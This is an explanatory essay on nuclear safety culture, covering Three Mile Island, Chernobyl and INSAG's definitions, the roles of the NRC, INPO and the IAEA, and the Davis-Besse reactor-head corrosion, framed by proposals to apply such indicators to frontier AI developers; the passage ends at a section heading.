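# Safety culture in the nuclear industry: its definition, its traits and how it is judged, from Chernobyl to proposals for AI companies

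## Who runs and checks nuclear plants, and why organisation matters to safety

Safety culture is the nuclear industry's term for the values and behaviours that make safety an organisation's overriding priority when it competes with output, schedule or cost. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets international nuclear safety standards, introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Regulators and plant operators have since tried to define indicators of safety culture that inspectors can look for. More recently, some writers have proposed applying these indicators to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

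### Heat, water and layers

In a nuclear power plant, uranium atoms split in the reactor core and heat water, and the resulting steam turns a turbine. To stop the splitting, operators drop control rods into the core to absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. An emergency stop of this kind is called a scram.

A reactor keeps producing heat after a scram because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 per cent of the heat of fission, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a twelve-member panel that President Carter appointed. In a large power station that is still a lot of heat, and water has to keep carrying it away. In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes through a broken pipe or an open valve faster than pumps replace it. Once the water drops below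 the top of the fuel, the fuel heats up. At roughly 2,200°F (1,200°C), the metal tubes around the fuel begin to react with the water, which damages them, produces hydrogen and lets radioactive material out. At about 5,200°F (2,900°C), the uranium fuel itself melts, and enough molten fuel could burn through the steel vessel that holds the core. The danger is the release of radioactive material from the fuel. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb.

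Designers address this with layers of protection. Three barriers stand between the fuel and the public: the sealed tubes, the steel vessel with its closed loop of pipes, and a containment building, which at Three Mile Island had concrete walls four feet thick. Emergency pumps, written procedures, trained operators and evacuation plans add further protection. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls this approach defence in depth. The NRC's *Defense in depth* describes the key as having independent, redundant layers, so that safety never depends on a single one, however strong. One definition in an NRC compilation extends the idea to all safety activities, "whether organizational, behavioral or equipment related", so a supervisor's habit of checking valves at shift change is also a layer.

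Layers of protection also hide faults. If one fails while the others hold, the plant keeps making electricity and nobody outside notices. Postponing a repair therefore does no harm that day, and probably none that year. The harm comes only when something else breaks and the plant needs the missing layer. Much the same is true of an alarm that staff have grown used to.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

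Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump failed. The plant had responded as designed, but the relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

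A control-room light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and could deliver about 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and feared that the system would fill completely. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, with no way of picking out the important ones, and the printer that logged them ran more than two and a half hours late. Water fell below the top of the core, and part of the core melted.

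The containment held, and NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem above background, compared with about 6 millirem for a chest X-ray. The President's Commission judged that the main health effect was severe, short-lived mental stress, and that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owners could repair the plant.

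Other investigators had already blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but it thought this explained little without knowing why trained people had turned them down. Part of the reason was their training. Candidates at Three Mile Island scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations, but a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass. The training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, which the operators faced during the accident.

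Another part was what the plant's managers had come to tolerate. One shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The plant's own procedure required staff to shut a backup valve whenever the pipe behind the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks, but nobody had shut the backup valve. Doing so would have stopped the leak.

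The accident is hard to blame on one bad shift because other people had foreseen it. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An NRC official raised the same likely error in January 1978. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An engineer at another utility sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis, and the company took nine months to reply. None of these warnings reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox also didn't tell its customers that such valves had stuck open nine times before. Even if a warning had reached the plant,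 it might not have reached the operators, because staff without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from other plants, routing could take months, and the training department covered operating experience at other plants in one two-hour class a year.

The commission concluded that the basic problems were "people-related", meaning they lay in the whole system of companies and regulators, and that meeting regulations had become a substitute for safety. One of its members, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, thought this went too far. In his separate statement he argued that the safety equipment had worked despite the errors, that the accident had shown that layered protection worked, and that the industry was already correcting the faults in its training. He had a point about the containment. The commission had also studied one utility closely, and said its verdict on the industry depended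 on that utility being typical. But however well the equipment worked, the history of the warnings shows that several organisations had the knowledge that would have prevented the accident and no reliable way of getting it to the people at the controls.

### Who can compel and who can only advise

The company that holds the licence to operate a plant, the licensee, is legally responsible for its safety. The commission found that Metropolitan Edison, the licensee at Three Mile Island, lacked the knowledge and staff to run the plant adequately. The commission wanted the licensee to remain responsible even during an accident, and wanted the regulator to set stricter requirements for becoming a licensee.

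The NRC is that regulator in the United States. Congress created it through a 1974 law that split the Atomic Energy Commission, so that the same people would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power. The NRC grants licences, writes binding rules, inspects plants, imposes fines and can order a reactor to shut down. After Three Mile Island, it expanded its resident inspector programme so that at least two inspectors work full time at each plant, and it began to publish periodic assessments of each licensee's performance.

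In March 2026, Nilsen reported in CNN's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that NRC officials were proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, though they would keep the resident inspectors. The White House budget office could also now review the agency's reactor safety rules. Officials defended the cuts, saying that mature programmes yield few findings. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, said the country no longer had an independent regulator.

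The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the industry's own body, and it evaluates its members' plants against industry standards that go beyond what the law requires. INPO's *our history* dates the founding to December 1979 and credits the President's Commission, but work on the new body began before the commission reported. On 5 September, almost two months before the report, Loftness (1979), of the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, sent the NRC's chairman a draft paper on setting it up, and the commission's own report called it "recently created". The utilities had a motive to move early, since INPO, as Schaefer described it in the 2002 radio report *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, encourages the industry to police itself and so head off tighter federal regulation.

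INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Its members fund it, utility chief executives sit on its board, and it has some 300 staff plus about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to its executive vice president, Jeff Place (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Its only function directly connected to NRC regulation is running the process that accredits utilities' training programmes. The NRC checks each year that this process meets the agency's training rule.

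INPO has considerable influence even though membership is voluntary. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member and that insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told him that INPO's scrutiny was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The arrangement depends on operators' shared fear that one accident could ruin them all, and not all newcomers feel it. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

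Secrecy is the larger difficulty for outsiders. INPO sends its event reports to plant operators in confidence, and the public learned of its findings on later trouble at Davis-Besse only because somebody leaked them to the *New York Times*. INPO examines plants more closely than the NRC does but mostly keeps its findings within the industry, while the NRC publishes its findings and can compel operators to act.

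The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work across borders. Operators founded it after Chernobyl, about ten years after INPO, to share experience and good practice. It has more than 120 members, which operate over 430 reactors. One of WANO's regional centres is in INPO's Atlanta headquarters. Like INPO, WANO has no legal power over a plant.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has inspectors who check under binding agreements that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has less power over safety. It sends review teams to plants when a government invites them, and it publishes safety standards, but a standard generally binds a licensee only once national law or a national regulator adopts it. INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, writes numbered reports that have no force beyond the authority of its members. The industry took the term safety culture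 from these reports.

### Recording problems, and the price of stopping

Much of what these bodies look at when they visit a plant comes from one system, the corrective action programme. Place told Gallier that every US utility must have one. A worker who notices a leaking valve or a confusing procedure files a report. Staff rank the problem by its importance to safety, investigate its cause in as much depth as the ranking warrants, assign a fix with a due date, and later check that the fix worked. They also search the accumulated reports for patterns, recently with AI tools.

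Three Mile Island shows how such a process fails. The relief valve had already stuck open once, about a year before the accident, and the company responded by installing the indicator light that later misled the operators. It had a record of the problem, but its repair dealt with the wrong thing. The company had also failed for 18 months to fix trouble with the water purifiers that probably set off the accident. Neither the purifiers nor the relief valve counted as "safety-related" under the NRC's rules, so the company's quality checks did not cover them. The plant also had no group responsible for receiving employees' safety concerns.

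Repairs compete with output because some require a shutdown. American reactors stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months, mostly in spring and autumn, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Managers who learn of a possible defect between refuellings must decide whether it can wait. Stopping is expensive because the utility must replace the lost electricity. The President's Commission published estimates of $678 million to $1,128 million for replacement power at Three Mile Island, assuming the reactor would return between January 1983 and January 1985. That is about half a million dollars a day for one reactor, in 1979 money. The present figure varies with the plant and the power market, but Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million.

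Replacement energy costs are also one of the factors that the regulator, the NRC, must weigh before it requires a modification, according to a study of those costs at 109 reactors done for the agency.

INPO's answer is that safety is profitable. Place argues that costs fall as plants improve, and Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Over a decade that may well be right. It is less help to a manager who gets a suspicious reading in February and has a refuelling stop booked for April. The cost of shutting down early is certain, while the accident it might prevent is improbable, and nobody would see that it had been prevented. A company's safety culture is how it usually settles that choice and whether its employees feel able to press for the shutdown.

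Anyone judging safety culture first needs a definition that separates it from good luck and good equipment. Then they need behaviours that an outsider can observe, enough evidence to reach a verdict on a particular organisation, and a way to act on that verdict while the plant is still running and nothing has visibly gone wrong. Nieh has already defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the strength of the industry's safety culture, so a wrong verdict could now lead directly to too few inspections. INSAG provided the definition in the years after Chernobyl.

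## Defining safety culture: what the IAEA wrote after Chernobyl

INSAG's definition of safety culture came out of an argument about who or what caused the Chernobyl accident. In 1986 the group put most of the blame on the operators and introduced the term as part of the remedy. By 1992 it gave more weight to the reactor's design and the Soviet organisations behind it, and it used the term for a failing common to the operators, the design and the organisations. Blaming the accident mainly on the operators makes safety culture look like a matter of their discipline.

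### The test that destroyed Unit 4

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a Soviet type of reactor in which water boils inside vertical tubes that run through a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. The water carries heat away but also absorbs some neutrons. When it turns to steam it absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this tendency a positive void coefficient. At full power, the heating of the fuel slowed the reaction more than the steam sped it up. Below about 20 per cent of full power, the steam had the stronger effect, and a small rise in power tended to grow.

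INSAG and Soviet experts reconstructed the accident in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The operators were using a maintenance shutdown to run a test. If a plant loses outside electricity, its diesel generators need time to start. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could run an emergency pump for 40 to 50 seconds in the meantime. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage dropped too fast. Electrical specialists led the test, the staff assumed it would not affect the reactor's safety, and it went ahead without formal approval from the plant's safety group.

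Operators began lowering the power at 1 a.m. on 25 April 1986. At 2 p.m., with the reactor at half power, they blocked the emergency cooling system so that it would not start by mistake. The grid's dispatcher asked them to keep supplying electricity, and the unit ran for about nine more hours with the emergency cooling still blocked. When they resumed lowering the power, it fell to about 30 megawatts of heat, far below the 700 to 1,000 in the test plan. (Full power was 3,200.) After its power falls, a reactor accumulates xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and holds the power down further. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to compensate, and by 1 a.m. on 26 April they had the reactor steady at 200 megawatts.

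They went ahead at that level. They switched on two more cooling pumps, making eight, and the extra water left less steam in the core, so they had to pull the rods out even further. They had also disabled some of the signals that would have stopped the reactor automatically, including the one for the loss of both turbines, which they disabled so that they could repeat the test.

At 1:23:04 the operators cut the steam to the turbine. The pumps running off it slowed down, less water reached the core and more of it boiled. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the button for a scram, an emergency shutdown that drives the control rods into the core. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod started down from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water, which also absorbs neutrons, out of the bottom of the channel. This briefly sped up the reaction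 in the lower part of the core, which engineers call the positive scram effect. By Soviet calculations, the power reached a hundred times its full value within four seconds. The fuel burst, steam threw off the plate of at least 1,000 tonnes above the core, and a second explosion hurled out fuel and graphite. By the time INSAG reported, 31 plant workers and emergency responders had died and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people.

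### 1986: a term without a definition

Soviet scientists presented their account to more than 500 experts in Vienna in the last week of August 1986, and INSAG wrote its report, INSAG-1, the following week. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another. It concluded that errors and rule-breaking by the staff were the major factors, and wrote of a "series of wilful violations of procedure, extraordinary as they were". About half a minute before the test, a printout had shown how few rods remained in the core, and INSAG thought the operators should have shut the reactor down immediately.

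INSAG did report, as did the press, that the void coefficient had made the reactor hard to control at low power. Days before the meeting, analysts who had read the Soviet account told the Los Angeles Times (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*) that human error was the overriding cause and the design was a complication. The Soviet delegation did not mention the fault in the rods.

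The term appears in the fifth of INSAG's twelve general conclusions. The group wanted one senior member of the operations staff to hold complete authority over safety, and it wanted plants to review their procedures properly and supplement them with "the creation and maintenance of a 'nuclear safety culture'". It described this as a process of reinforcement to be used alongside "the necessary disciplinary measures". The conclusion doesn't define the term, but in context it seems to mean that operators should want to follow the rules as well as fear breaking them.

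The term's origins give reason for suspicion. INSAG coined it without explaining what it covered, and its evidence came from a government with a strong interest in blaming one night shift. Talk of the operators' culture put no pressure on the designers of the other RBMK reactors, and a foreign utility could assume that its own staff's culture was better. The IAEA's director general conceded part of this in 1991, when he wrote that the early reports had left the meaning "open to interpretation" and had given no guidance on how to assess safety culture.

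INSAG can answer some of the suspicion. It warned in 1986 that it would be surprising if such a hurried report proved correct in every detail. Its first recommendation was for designs that operators could not easily wreck, by mistake or on purpose. The term "safety culture" may have been convenient for the Soviet nuclear establishment in 1986, but by 1992 it no longer was.

### 1992: the same term, a wider target

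Two Soviet committees re-examined the accident, one of them led by Nikolai Shteynberg for the state nuclear regulator. INSAG used their findings to revise its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. Several actions that had been described as violations turned out not to have broken any rules.

| Charge against the operators in INSAG-1 | Revised view in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
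| They blocked the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer had the power to authorise this and did. It played no part in the accident, but leaving the system blocked for so long showed a poor safety culture. |
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, against the rules. | No such rule existed. INSAG had relied on oral statements by Soviet experts. |
| They let the power fall to 30 megawatts through an error. | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have been at fault. |
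| They disabled the automatic shutdown for loss of both turbines, which would have saved the reactor. | Normal procedures required this at low power. The shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
| They kept too few rods in the core. | True, but they did not know how much the limit mattered for safety. The computer that worked out the figure stood about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes. |

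INSAG still faulted the crew. When they could not get the power back up to the planned level, they changed the test on the spot, without independent review, instead of halting it. They had also raised almost all the control rods so far that a scram would have been too slow even without the fault in the graphite.

But the designers had known about that fault for three years, since engineers found it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design organisation told the other RBMK plants about it and announced design changes and limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods, but introduced neither. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also pointed to serious weaknesses in the RBMK, but the staff at Chernobyl didn't know its cause. Warnings had failed to reach Three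 Mile Island in much the same way before the accident there, and the IAEA's director general noted in his foreword that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident. The Soviet regulator had approved the RBMK although the reactor broke many of the country's own design rules, and the regulator had too little independence to resist pressure for output.

In 1992 INSAG wrote that the accident could "be said to have flowed from deficient safety culture", at the plant and throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, operated and regulated reactors. In 1986, when the term was coined, INSAG had named human errors and violations, made worse by features of the reactor, as the cause, and offered safety culture as a remedy. Later accounts tend to merge the two. *Safety culture*, a page by the Ukrainian nuclear operator Energoatom, correctly dates the concept to 1986 but also reports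 that the IAEA named its absence as the cause of the disaster, which INSAG did not say in anything like those words until 1992.

The blocked cooling system is awkward evidence for that diagnosis. The chief engineer had approved the block and it did no harm, yet INSAG counted it against the plant. Anyone who judges safety culture has to be able to criticize a practice that did no harm, because the aim is to find weaknesses before they cause any. But after an accident almost any lax practice looks like a symptom, and INSAG had no similar record to compare from a Soviet plant that had avoided a serious accident.

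Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, ran the test, and a Soviet court sentenced him to ten years in a labour camp over the accident. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995), he argued that INSAG had not gone nearly far enough. He maintained that the crew had pressed the scram button calmly, to shut down a reactor they had finished with. He argued that the power record showed no surge before that, so the scram caused the explosion and did not merely worsen it. INSAG had left this question open, and it still does not claim to know what started the surge.

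He disputed the charge about the rods with a calculation. The operators had let the margin fall from the permitted minimum, the equivalent of 15 rods, to eight. According to a published Russian study, a change of 25 rods altered the void effect by 0.5 per cent, so the missing seven rods added 0.5 × 7/25, or 0.14 per cent. The void effect was already between 2.5 and 3.0 per cent. By this calculation, the crew's lapse increased the hazard by about a twentieth. He added that engineers afterwards had to put 80 extra neutron absorbers into the core, which suggests how far the original design was from safe.

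Dyatlov also argued that calling off the test at the last moment would have made no difference, since the crew would have pressed the same button. If he is right, following INSAG-1's advice to shut down as soon as the printout appeared would have caused the explosion about a minute earlier.

He had good reason to shift the blame, but INSAG had already accepted his central point. It wrote that it didn't really matter whether the positive scram was the final step in the accident, only that such a fault existed and could have been. He is less convincing about the change of plan. By his own account, he had chosen the 700-megawatt figure for an unrelated check on safety valves, and he settled for 200 because he thought it was enough. That fairly answers the charge of breaking a rule, but it leaves out that nobody independent asked whether 200 was safe. A reviewer at the plant would probably have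 lacked the facts needed to say no, because the designers had never properly passed them on. Better discipline on the night shift would not have fixed the wider lack of oversight. Shteynberg told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International (NEI) that one leading Soviet institution had enjoyed "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition", and that this had bred arrogance.

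### The definition of 1991

INSAG wrote its definition between these two accounts of the accident. INSAG-3, a 1988 report on basic safety principles, made a first attempt. It described safety culture as "the personal dedication and accountability of all individuals" whose work bears on plant safety, and listed a questioning attitude and the prevention of complacency among its elements. This is still largely about people's characters. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, gave the standard definition, "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

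INSAG said it had worded its definition to cover structure as well as attitude. An attitude might be an operator's readiness to stop when a reading looks wrong. Characteristics can be structural, such as a reporting line, a training budget or a rule about overtime, and an organisation can have these whatever its staff feel. INSAG included attitude because it thought people could carry out good practices mechanically, and it wanted them to act "with alertness, due thought and full knowledge".

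INSAG's definition names organisations as well as individuals, so a plant's safety culture can be judged poor without blaming any one person. The report also covers governments, regulators, research bodies and design offices, so the 1992 verdict on the Soviet system applied a scope that INSAG had already published.

The phrase about priority is harder to interpret. INSAG wanted each operator to publish a policy under which safety could override "the demands of production or project schedules", but elsewhere in the report it said more mildly that this might happen "on occasion". The priority cannot be taken quite literally, because the safest reactor is one that never starts, and INSAG accepted that some risk always remains. The end of the definition limits the priority by giving each issue attention in proportion to its significance, so a trivial fault need not stop the plant.

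Ignalina exposes a weakness in that limit. The people who heard about the positive scram effect in 1983 seem to have thought it insignificant, and they gave it about as much attention as they thought it deserved. An organisation can be sincere about safety and still be wrong about what is dangerous. INSAG partly addressed this by making knowledge and training elements of safety culture, along with a duty to keep checking old safety analyses against new findings. So anyone judging safety culture also has to judge technical competence, and can't do that by asking people about their values.

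INSAG argued that attitudes can be observed because intangible qualities "lead naturally to tangible manifestations", which can serve as indicators. This is plausible, but an inspector has to reason in the other direction and infer culture from behaviour. INSAG's point about mechanical practice shows why that is risky, since a plant can have complete records and punctual meetings without much thought behind them.

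### Three levels and the first indicators

INSAG sorted its expectations into three levels. At the policy level, the legislature has to give the regulator enough staff, money and freedom from interference. The operating company's top management has to publish a safety policy, provide the resources, set up an internal unit to oversee nuclear safety and invite outsiders to review the company's practices. Directors should have plant safety on the agenda of their board meetings.

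Managers turn the policy into working conditions. They define who is responsible for what, control how people do the work, train staff to understand the consequences of mistakes, and audit the results. They also decide on rewards, and INSAG wanted no bonuses based on output alone. It asked managers to treat errors mainly as a source of experience but to discipline repeated or gross negligence, without being so harsh that staff hide their mistakes. The tone was less disciplinary than in 1986.

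At the third level, individuals respond to what their managers have set up. INSAG summed up a good response as a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before a task, a worker asks what could go wrong and what to do if it does. During the task, the worker follows the procedure, takes no shortcuts, and stops to think when something unexpected happens. INSAG thought this level especially important, although it also wrote that safety culture flows down from senior management.

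The group expected everyone in the industry to respond to all this by saying, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions. The appendix has more than 140 numbered entries, about three-quarters of them for the companies that run plants. These are the first published indicators of safety culture. INSAG meant them to provoke self-examination and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist. It gave no model answers, but readers can infer good ones from the body of the report.

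- "How frequently are production requirements permitted to interfere with scheduled training?" A good answer is a number, with the records of the cancelled sessions and the dates on which staff made them up. A flat "never" would need checking.
- Do managers use a delay in start-up to show that safety comes first? Good evidence would be workers who can name the last such delay and remember what the plant manager told the people who were anxious to restart.
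- What would an operator do about a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake? He should stop, ask, and wait for somebody with the authority to correct it. Carrying on regardless is a bad answer, and so is improvising a better step, which is roughly what the Chernobyl crew did with the power level.
- Can staff give examples of what the company's safety policy means? The IAEA's *Examples of Safety Culture Practices* (1997) includes a utility that wrote each person's responsibilities into one short policy and held back from issuing many more. At a plant like that, a maintenance worker should be able to describe a job that he or she did differently because of it.
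- "What is the appeal route if the first level of notification is ineffective?" INSAG addressed this to research organisations whose new results might invalidate an old safety analysis. A good answer names a person outside the normal chain of command and a case in which somebody went to that person. The engineers who discovered the fault at Ignalina needed a route like this.

Most of these questions ask for a specific example, which is harder to invent than an opinion. Some of the answers can also be checked against documents. The results still depend on the questioner's skill, and INSAG set no threshold for passing. In 1997 the IAEA also cautioned that the same practice might be a goal at one plant, routine at a second and a step backwards at a third, depending on how far each plant's safety culture had developed. By then the agency had run more than 30 seminars on safety culture in over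 25 countries.

INSAG also listed some numerical measures, including the share of time a plant is available, unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses to staff, overdue work orders and the time safety systems are out of service. It thought that performance reflected safety culture in the long term. In the short term, the figures can be badly misleading. According to INSAG-1, Chernobyl's Unit 4 had run very successfully for three years and was the most successful RBMK. An inspector would have learned more from the number of overdue repairs, or the hours the emergency cooling was blocked, than from the unit's output.

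### From advice to requirement

INSAG-4 was only advice. In 2016 the IAEA published a safety standard on the subject, *Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2). It replaced a 2006 standard on management systems. Under Requirement 12 of the new standard, everyone in an organisation, from senior managers downwards, must foster a strong safety culture.

The agency kept INSAG's definition but changed the requirements around it. GSR Part 2 applies to any organisation whose work involves radiation risks, including hospitals and users of industrial sources as well as power plants, and it explicitly covers the regulator. It treats leadership as a separate subject and requires senior managers to commission regular assessments of their organisation's safety culture, where INSAG had only encouraged self-examination. INSAG's wording also remains in national rules. Ukraine's 2024 rule, as Energoatom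 quotes it, defines safety culture as a set of features of the organisation and of individuals that gives plant safety problems priority according to their importance.

The IAEA has since worked with organisations of operators and regulators on a harmonised model, because plants were being held to several lists of traits at once. The model has ten traits, with specific behaviours under each. Much of it would have been familiar to INSAG in 1991, including the questioning attitude, communication and continuous learning. The clearest addition is a separate trait for raising concerns. INSAG-4 includes questions on whether junior staff can take a worry directly to the plant manager and whether managers reward people who do, but none on whether those people fear retaliation. The new trait draws heavily on American practice, and on definitions in which INPO and the NRC replaced INSAG's characteristics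 and attitudes with values and behaviours.

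## Davis-Besse, 2002: what a weak safety culture looked like and why nobody flagged it

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, eighteen months before the same fault wrecked the reactor at Three Mile Island. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving a thin metal lining to hold in the cooling water. No accident had occurred, and until then the NRC had considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. INSAG had published its definition of safety culture in 1991, and the plant's own paperwork had shown signs of the damage for about four years.

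### How a small leak made a large hole

In a pressurized water reactor such as Davis-Besse, the cooling water reaches about 600°F but stays liquid because it is kept at a pressure of around 2,150 pounds per square inch. The lid of Davis-Besse's reactor vessel, called the head, was a carbon steel dome 18 feet across that weighed 80 tons. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it, most of them for control rods. They were made of a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack after years under stress in hot reactor water.

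The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. Water that escapes through a crack usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals of acid, which barely affect steel. But if some of it stays liquid, the acid grows more concentrated as the water evaporates and corrodes carbon steel quickly, at up to 4 inches a year according to a 1987 industry study. Dry crystals can also lie on top of wet acid and hide it, which apparently happened here.

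A long crack in the third nozzle let water onto the head. FirstEnergy estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, or about 36 gallons a day, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report on the NRC's part in the affair by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity beside the nozzle, 20 to 30 square inches in area, that went right through the 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Under it was a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was meant to protect the head from corrosion and was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident, and its emergency pumps would have had to keep the core cool.

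The company shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and to check the nozzles for cracks. It found some, and contractors began to cut away the damaged part of the third nozzle from below. According to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the cutting equipment behaved oddly on 6 March, and when workers withdrew it the nozzle tipped over until it rested against its neighbour. Six inches of solid steel should have held it upright. The company cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid off the head and saw the hole. (NRC documents give dates from 5 to 8 March for the discovery.) The company found the cavity only because a repair went wrong, and *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's report, attributes the discovery to chance.

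The NRC preliminarily estimated in 2004 that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, though it warned that nobody knew the rates of corrosion and cracking well. Davis-Besse had refuelled in 1998, 2000 and 2002. If the company had restarted the reactor after refuelling in 2002 without closely inspecting the nozzles, the next scheduled stop would have come about two years later, well after those 13 months had passed.

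### What people saw before 2001

The NRC and the industry had known about the danger for years. In 1987 two American plants found serious corrosion on their reactor heads, and in 1988 the NRC asked operators to set up programmes to control boric acid. It visited Davis-Besse in 1990 and judged the programme there acceptable. In 1991 a French plant found the first cracked nozzle in a reactor head. In 1993 American industry groups assured the NRC that if a nozzle leaked, staff would notice the acid on their regular inspections long before the steel was in danger. The NRC agreed. In an internal memo of 1994, its staff accepted that a leak could corrode the head, but estimated that the damage would take at least six to nine years to matter. French regulators required plants to take the insulation off and examine the nozzles at every refuelling, and French operators eventually replaced their heads.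 Japan replaced the heads it thought most vulnerable before it had found any cracks.

The American argument depended on somebody looking at the reactor head, which was difficult at Davis-Besse. The steel structure on top of the head had 18 openings of 5 by 7 inches, which staff called mouse-holes, and the insulation sat about 2 inches above the top of the head. The company could have altered the structure to give better access, but it put this off for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. It eventually had to buy a new head for $47 million.

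From 1998 the signs came faster, and both the company and the NRC knew about most of them.

| Sign | What FirstEnergy did | What the NRC made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from an unknown source rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in mid-1998. | It shut down in 1999 and repaired a relief valve. The leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25. | It judged the repair effective. The legal limit was 1 gallon a minute. |
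| Boric acid corroded bolts on a valve. | It promised a better corrosion programme. | It cited a violation in 1999, found the plans adequate and never checked the remaining ones. |
| Air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning needed it 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. | It made the cleaning routine. | It saw no need for extra inspections. |
| Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. | It searched for the cause and kept changing the filters. | Its inspectors called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel". |

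The leakage figures were the weakest of these clues. Staff calculated them by comparing estimated water levels, and the results could swing between positive and negative from day to day. FirstEnergy later estimated that the third nozzle accounted for only a small part of the leakage that remained after the valve repair. But detecting the acid and the rust did not require precise measurement, and the rust meant that carbon steel was corroding somewhere in the building. The company told NEI afterwards that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

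The best chance to catch the problem came during the refuelling outage of April 2000. Staff photographed rust-coloured acid on the head, and a company official said he had shown a report with the photographs to one of the NRC's two resident inspectors. The inspector didn't remember this but did not dispute it. He told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant and would have assumed the company would clean the head before restarting. The other inspector said much the same. The NRC task force concluded that the senior inspector had known of the deposits but had not told his supervisor or followed up. The regional inspector who oversaw the company's examination of the head had never heard of the NRC's own letters about boric acid.

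The company's work orders recorded the planned cleaning of the head as done, but staff had removed only some of the acid because the restart date limited their time. GAO reports that replacement power for that 42-day shutdown cost $23 million, or roughly $550,000 a day. At that rate, another week of cleaning would have cost about $4 million, and it would probably have exposed the leak and perhaps the beginning of the hole. Neither the company nor the inspectors thought there was a risk, so nobody weighed it against that cost.

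### Why the ratings stayed green

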